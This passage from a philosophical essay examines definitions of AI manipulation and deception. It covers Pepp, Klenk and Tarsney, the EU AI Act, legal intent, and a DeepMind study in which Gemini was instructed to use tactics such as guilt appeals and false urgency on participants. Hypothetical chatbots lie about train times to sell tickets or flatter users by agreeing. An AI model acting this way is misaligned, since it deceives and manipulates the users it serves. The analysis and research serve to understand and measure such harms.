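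Pepp and colleagues therefore add a second condition. A feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in this way helps explain why it is there. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally choose to. But how Daniel will react doesn't help explain why the stranger looks that way.

The second condition resembles Millikan's idea of a function. It fits the travel app, which kept the sentence about the last train because that sentence sold tickets. Whether the sentence is manipulative depends on how it sold them. Guests who bought a ticket because they learned when the last train leaves had a reason to buy. If the sentence worked mainly by sounding urgent, it bypassed their judgment, and the software kept it for that reason. Classifying the sentence this way requires finding out why it works, but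 not what the app intended.

The definition no longer counts accidents as manipulation, but some odd cases remain. A baby's cry can get exhausted parents out of bed before they have thought about anything, and babies presumably cry as they do partly because crying has this effect. The definition therefore seems to imply that newborns manipulate their parents. Pepp and colleagues could reply that the parents want to be able to hear the baby, so the cry doesn't bypass their judgment in the relevant way. That may be right, but the reply depends heavily on what "bypass" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that on a literal reading, none of Irving's tactics would count as manipulation, since none cuts out Tonya's deliberation completely, while on a loose reading, any appeal to feeling would count.

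Pepp and colleagues mean more than the looser sense of manipulation that the encyclopedia attributes to them. In the post, they deny that calling an algorithm manipulative is metaphorical or imprecise. In "Manipulative Machines", their chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), they tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of machines. Because this proposal is about what the word should mean, someone who prefers the older meaning can reject it without being mistaken about how any algorithm works.

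### Keeping the word for people

Nyholm's phrase "manipulation-like" lets people keep the older meaning of "manipulation". Whether the influence it describes is as bad as manipulation depends on why manipulation is wrong. If manipulation is wrong because the manipulator treats someone as a device to operate, the algorithm's influence may not be wrong in that way. If it is wrong because people end up acting on panic or false impressions, the algorithm's influence is just as bad.

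Calling an algorithm manipulative because its designer was careless makes it easy to say who is at fault, but it has the strange consequence that identical algorithms can be classified differently. Suppose two companies release the same algorithm. One tested it for months and could not have foreseen the insurrection videos, while the other tested nothing. Users of both services see the same videos for the same reasons, yet only the second company's algorithm would be manipulative.

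The two companies differ in how much they are to blame, and it seems better to say just that. Pepp and colleagues do so by treating the algorithm as the manipulator and holding companies responsible for taking precautions before releasing it.

Klenk's indifference view could count the algorithm as manipulative without appealing to the designer's intentions, because the aim of revealing reasons does not explain which videos it shows. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk starts instead from the person influenced, arguing that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour and need not involve anyone's intention. This account excludes Daniel's craving, because the stranger's looks are not an injustice. But it must specify which injustices matter, since an injustice also explains why a robbery victim hands over a wallet.

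### Stricter rules for AI than for people

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) judges statements by their effects on the audience. He proposes this standard only for AI systems and gives two main reasons for treating them differently from people.

Ordinary rules against deception refer to mental states, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have any. A person's mental states can't always be used instead. For example, a political campaign might use a language model to write individual text messages to voters, and some might be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing.

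Ordinary rules also tolerate a lot of mild deception. Lawyers say they are confident of an acquittal whether or not they are. A car manufacturer advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. This rarely does great harm, because people expect it and allow for it, and few speakers are much cleverer than their audience. Tarsney doubts that the same will be true of AI systems, which can write personally to millions of people and may learn to mislead them very effectively without saying anything false. People may also trust such systems too much. Tarsney says he follows navigation apps so blindly that one could easily route him past particular billboards or restaurants.

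These are reasons to worry about any speaker who has a huge audience, unusual skill or the blind trust of listeners. A simple chatbot on a village bakery's website may have none of these advantages, while an advertising agency may have the first two. Tarsney's distinction between AI and people is therefore a rough substitute for one between more and less powerful speakers, though it may be easier to write into a rule.

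Tarsney also rejects the definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which the last section applied to the travel app. He objects that ascribing intentions to a system is still difficult when we say only that it acts "as if" it had a covert intention. A system's behaviour might fit no coherent set of aims and still push people consistently in one direction. He also thinks manipulation needn't be covert, because people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still respond to it.

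### Belief and choice under better conditions

Tarsney compares what people believe and do after reading a statement with what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in such conditions, for a given question or choice, if

1. she has seen all the available information that is relevant to it, and
2. she has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under these conditions. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under the same conditions.

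Suppose a guest thinks there is a 50% chance that the last train leaves at ten, but would put it at 70% after studying every published timetable. A message that raises the guest's estimate to 80% isn't deceptive, because it brings the estimate closer to 70%. One that raises it to 95% is deceptive, because it overshoots and leaves the guest 25 points away instead of 20. Choices can't be measured by distance in this way, so Tarsney compares two options. A message that tends to make the guest leave, when the guest would otherwise have stayed, is manipulative if the guest would consider leaving worse after informed reflection.

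Tarsney uses "endorse" to mean what the better-informed person would approve of for her actual self, which can differ from what she would do once informed. For example, a guest who hasn't seen a timetable may do well to look one up, even though she wouldn't need to if she were already informed.

Tarsney avoids using truth and the person's real interests as the standard because he wants to rule out paternalism. A system that aimed only at rational beliefs might conceal evidence about vaccine side effects so that people would correctly believe that vaccines are generally safe. A system that aimed at good choices might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. He thinks permitting this would amount to letting developers or regulators promote their own beliefs and values.

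### How the conditions are fixed

Byrnes doubted that unlimited reflection has a definite result. Tarsney's conditions are more modest, because he wants researchers to be able to approximate them and see what people conclude. The person sees only information available to humanity as a whole, such as the public internet. She may misunderstand it, reason badly or run out of time.

Even so, somebody has to present the information. Ms. Jackson, the patient who rejected a treatment after hearing its death rate, would see both the death rate and the survival rate, but one would have to come first. On a complicated question, the relevant records might fill a library, and somebody would have to select from them. If two fair selections led her to endorse different choices, the same statement would count as manipulative under one selection but not the other. Researchers could try several presentations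 and classify a statement as manipulative only when the results agreed, but some disputed questions might then have no answer.

The restriction to public information causes a different problem. Suppose an AI assistant takes the host's place in version (c) of the train remark and truthfully mentions the train so that the guest will miss a visitor only the assistant knows about. A guest who had studied everything on the internet would still have no reason to stay, so the definition doesn't count the remark as manipulative. The same is true if a company's chatbot recommends a product without disclosing a defect that the company never made public. The natural fix is to include whatever the speaker or its operator knows. The definition would then depend on facts about the speaker again, but a company's files are easier to inspect than a model's aims.

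Because people in semi-ideal conditions may reason badly, an accurate explanation can count as deceptive under Tarsney's definition. Suppose a man would still believe, even after a week of reading all the studies, that a vaccine causes an illness it doesn't cause. A chatbot explains the evidence clearly and changes his mind. By this definition the chatbot has deceived him, because it moved him away from the belief he would have endorsed after that week. Tarsney could reply that the man would have read equally clear explanations during the week. That reply works only if those explanations would also have changed his mind when he read them among hundreds of other documents.

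The definition also leaves out how a statement influences people. If a patient would choose a drug after informed reflection, a chatbot that frightened her into taking it wouldn't count as manipulating her, although it would count as deceiving her if it invented the danger. Tarsney accepts that a system may lead people to wise choices by means other than deliberation. Many patients would object to being frightened into a choice even if they agreed with it.

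Applying the definition directly would require measuring three things for many people: what each believes or chooses at first, what they believe or choose after reading the system's statements, and what they endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours for a single model, and companies can cheaply produce new variants. He therefore proposes training other AI systems to flag misleading statements and supply the missing context. He would also require AI-generated content to carry the name of the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. The prompt would show whether someone had encouraged the system to mislead, so evidence about human intentions would still be useful, even though the definition doesn't mention them.

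### Purpose and effect in the law

The European Union's AI Act refers to both purpose and effect. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

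The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that anyone aimed to distort behaviour, but "purposefully" seems to require an aim. One way to reconcile them is to require purpose only in the choice of technique, not in its result. An online shop that adds a countdown clock to hurry its customers has chosen a technique on purpose, even if it never expected anyone to spend money they needed for rent.

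The travel app is harder to classify, because nobody picked the sentence about the last train in order to hurry people. The app falls outside the ban if a technique is purposeful only when a person chose it for its effect, but it might fall within the ban if a technique can be purposeful because its effect explains why the software uses it, as Pepp and colleagues' definition would suggest. Under Recital 29 of the Act, a provider need not intend significant harm, but this doesn't settle whether somebody must have chosen the technique. Article 5's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation also mentions the objective or the effect but leaves out "purposefully". The app probably falls outside the ban on either reading, because an unnecessary train ticket is hardly a significant harm.

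Courts in the United States have long attributed intentions without looking into anyone's mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a man agreed in writing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer that he meant to sell. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay conclude that intent in law is a tool for deciding when an agreement binds someone, who deserves blame, and who must guard against a risk.

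On their view, a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. The same conduct might qualify in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial. They suggest considering

- how far the system chose its own means,
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles,
- whether its design led people to rely on it,
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain, and
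- how risky the setting is, for example because the users are children.

The responsibility would fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy or use the system. Gervais and Nay oppose making AI systems legal persons.

The first two considerations resemble ordinary evidence of intention. The others are reasons to hold a company responsible whether or not its system intended anything. If nobody can explain why a chatbot gave bad advice, a court might reasonably expect the company to show that it wasn't at fault, but the lack of an explanation isn't evidence that the chatbot meant to give bad advice. Gervais and Nay agree that their considerations don't prove intention in any deeper sense. It might therefore be clearer to say that the company is responsible for the conduct, without calling the conduct intentional.

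The lawsuit that Gervais and Nay discuss at most length, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a fourteen-year-old who took his own life after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI platform. The complaint alleged that the companies had designed a system that foreseeably endangered vulnerable users and had failed to provide adequate safeguards. It didn't allege that the chatbot intended harm. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its replies were protected speech. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on those grounds. According to Gervais and Nay, the court asked whether designing and releasing the chatbot had created an unreasonable risk, and didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. The court had not yet considered whether the allegations were true.

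### Counting manipulative replies

Researchers who measure manipulation also have to decide how to treat intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) includes intention in its definition, under which a manipulator influences people by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

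Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of these participants, Gemini also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

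To count manipulative behaviour, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on people or institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was told only which side to argue for.

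The scoring didn't establish whether Gemini did any of this deliberately. A few of the definitions use words that suggest a purpose, such as "attempts" to destabilise someone's sense of reality, but the judging model had only the text to go on. A companion chatbot that answered a goodbye with "Leaving already? I'll be so lonely" could score as appealing to guilt, whatever explained the reply. (Akbulut and colleagues didn't test companion chatbots, but they recommend studying companionship and romance next.)

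The researchers varied intention through their prompts to the tested model. In simulated conversations, with language models playing the participants, the model used the tactics in 64.5% of its replies when told to manipulate, 22.3% when given only a side to argue for, and 1.9% when told to help the user reach a decision. The goal it was given therefore made a large difference to its behaviour, though the judge didn't need to know that goal to score it.

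Scoring was still difficult with intention left out. Somebody has to judge whether a warning exaggerates a danger, and people differ about that. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. In a small comparison, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary raters agreed with the experts even less.

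The researchers measured effects separately, by comparing the people who had chatted with those who had read the cards. In the policy studies, 232 of 508 participants whose first view was opposed to the one Gemini argued for changed sides when it had only a side to argue for. Of the comparable participants who read the cards, 174 of 553 changed sides. The odds were therefore 232 to 276 in one group and 174 to 379 in the other, which gives an odds ratio of

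(232 / 276) / (174 / 379) ≈ 1.83.

A ratio of 1 would mean that chatting made no difference. The table gives the ratios for changing sides and for committing money.

| Subject | Changed sides: told to manipulate | Changed sides: given only a side | Committed money: told to manipulate | Committed money: given only a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
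| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In the policy studies, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but the small differences in effect between the two versions could easily be due to chance. Participants tended to change their minds less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where Gemini maligned other groups or cast doubt on people or institutions. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, but they suggest that counting tactics is a poor way to predict effects, as Akbulut and colleagues conclude.

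The effects also don't measure manipulation, since good arguments may have changed participants' minds. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy". To apply Tarsney's definition, they would have needed to know what participants would have endorsed after seeing the evidence on both sides and taking time to think. Some of the 232 people who changed sides might have moved closer to the view they would have endorsed under those conditions.

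### Accidents and honest mistakes

If Helen's honest mistake about the lease led Paul to make a phone call he would have regretted on reflection, a definition based only on effects would make her a manipulator, which hardly anyone would accept.

Tarsney can answer that his definitions don't apply to Helen, and that a standard based on effects makes sense for AI systems, just as it makes sense to recall cars with faulty brakes even though brakes have no intentions. His definitions also concern what a statement *tends* to do, so a system that gives the right time isn't deceptive just because one guest misunderstands it.

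The comparison with brakes is a good defence of acting on accidental harm, although it makes "deceptive" and "manipulative" odd names for the fault. The standard could also encourage companies to train their chatbots to say little and agree often, because Tarsney's definitions don't count a statement as deceptive or manipulative if it leaves people's beliefs and choices unchanged. If a user is already far too confident about a business plan, a chatbot that simply agrees hasn't made the user's beliefs any less accurate. To remove this incentive, the standard would also have to count failures to correct people, and someone would have to decide how often a chatbot should correct them.

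Accidents also call for different remedies. Suppose the last train leaves at midnight, but the chatbots of three travel companies all tell a party guest that it leaves at ten. The first chatbot has an old timetable. The second learned in training that early times sell more tickets. The third follows its company's instruction to lie. If the guest leaves the party early as a result but would have preferred to stay, all three chatbots have deceived and manipulated the guest by Tarsney's definitions. Pepp and colleagues' condition excludes the first, because the error's effect on guests doesn't explain why the chatbot makes it. Only the third case clearly involves someone who meant to deceive.

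A regulator who wants to protect guests has a reason to act in all three cases, but needs to know more than the effect to choose a remedy. The first company can solve its problem with a new timetable, and the third has to withdraw its instruction. If the second company corrects the departure time but keeps rewarding sales, its chatbot may soon make another claim that helps sell tickets, such as that only two seats are left.
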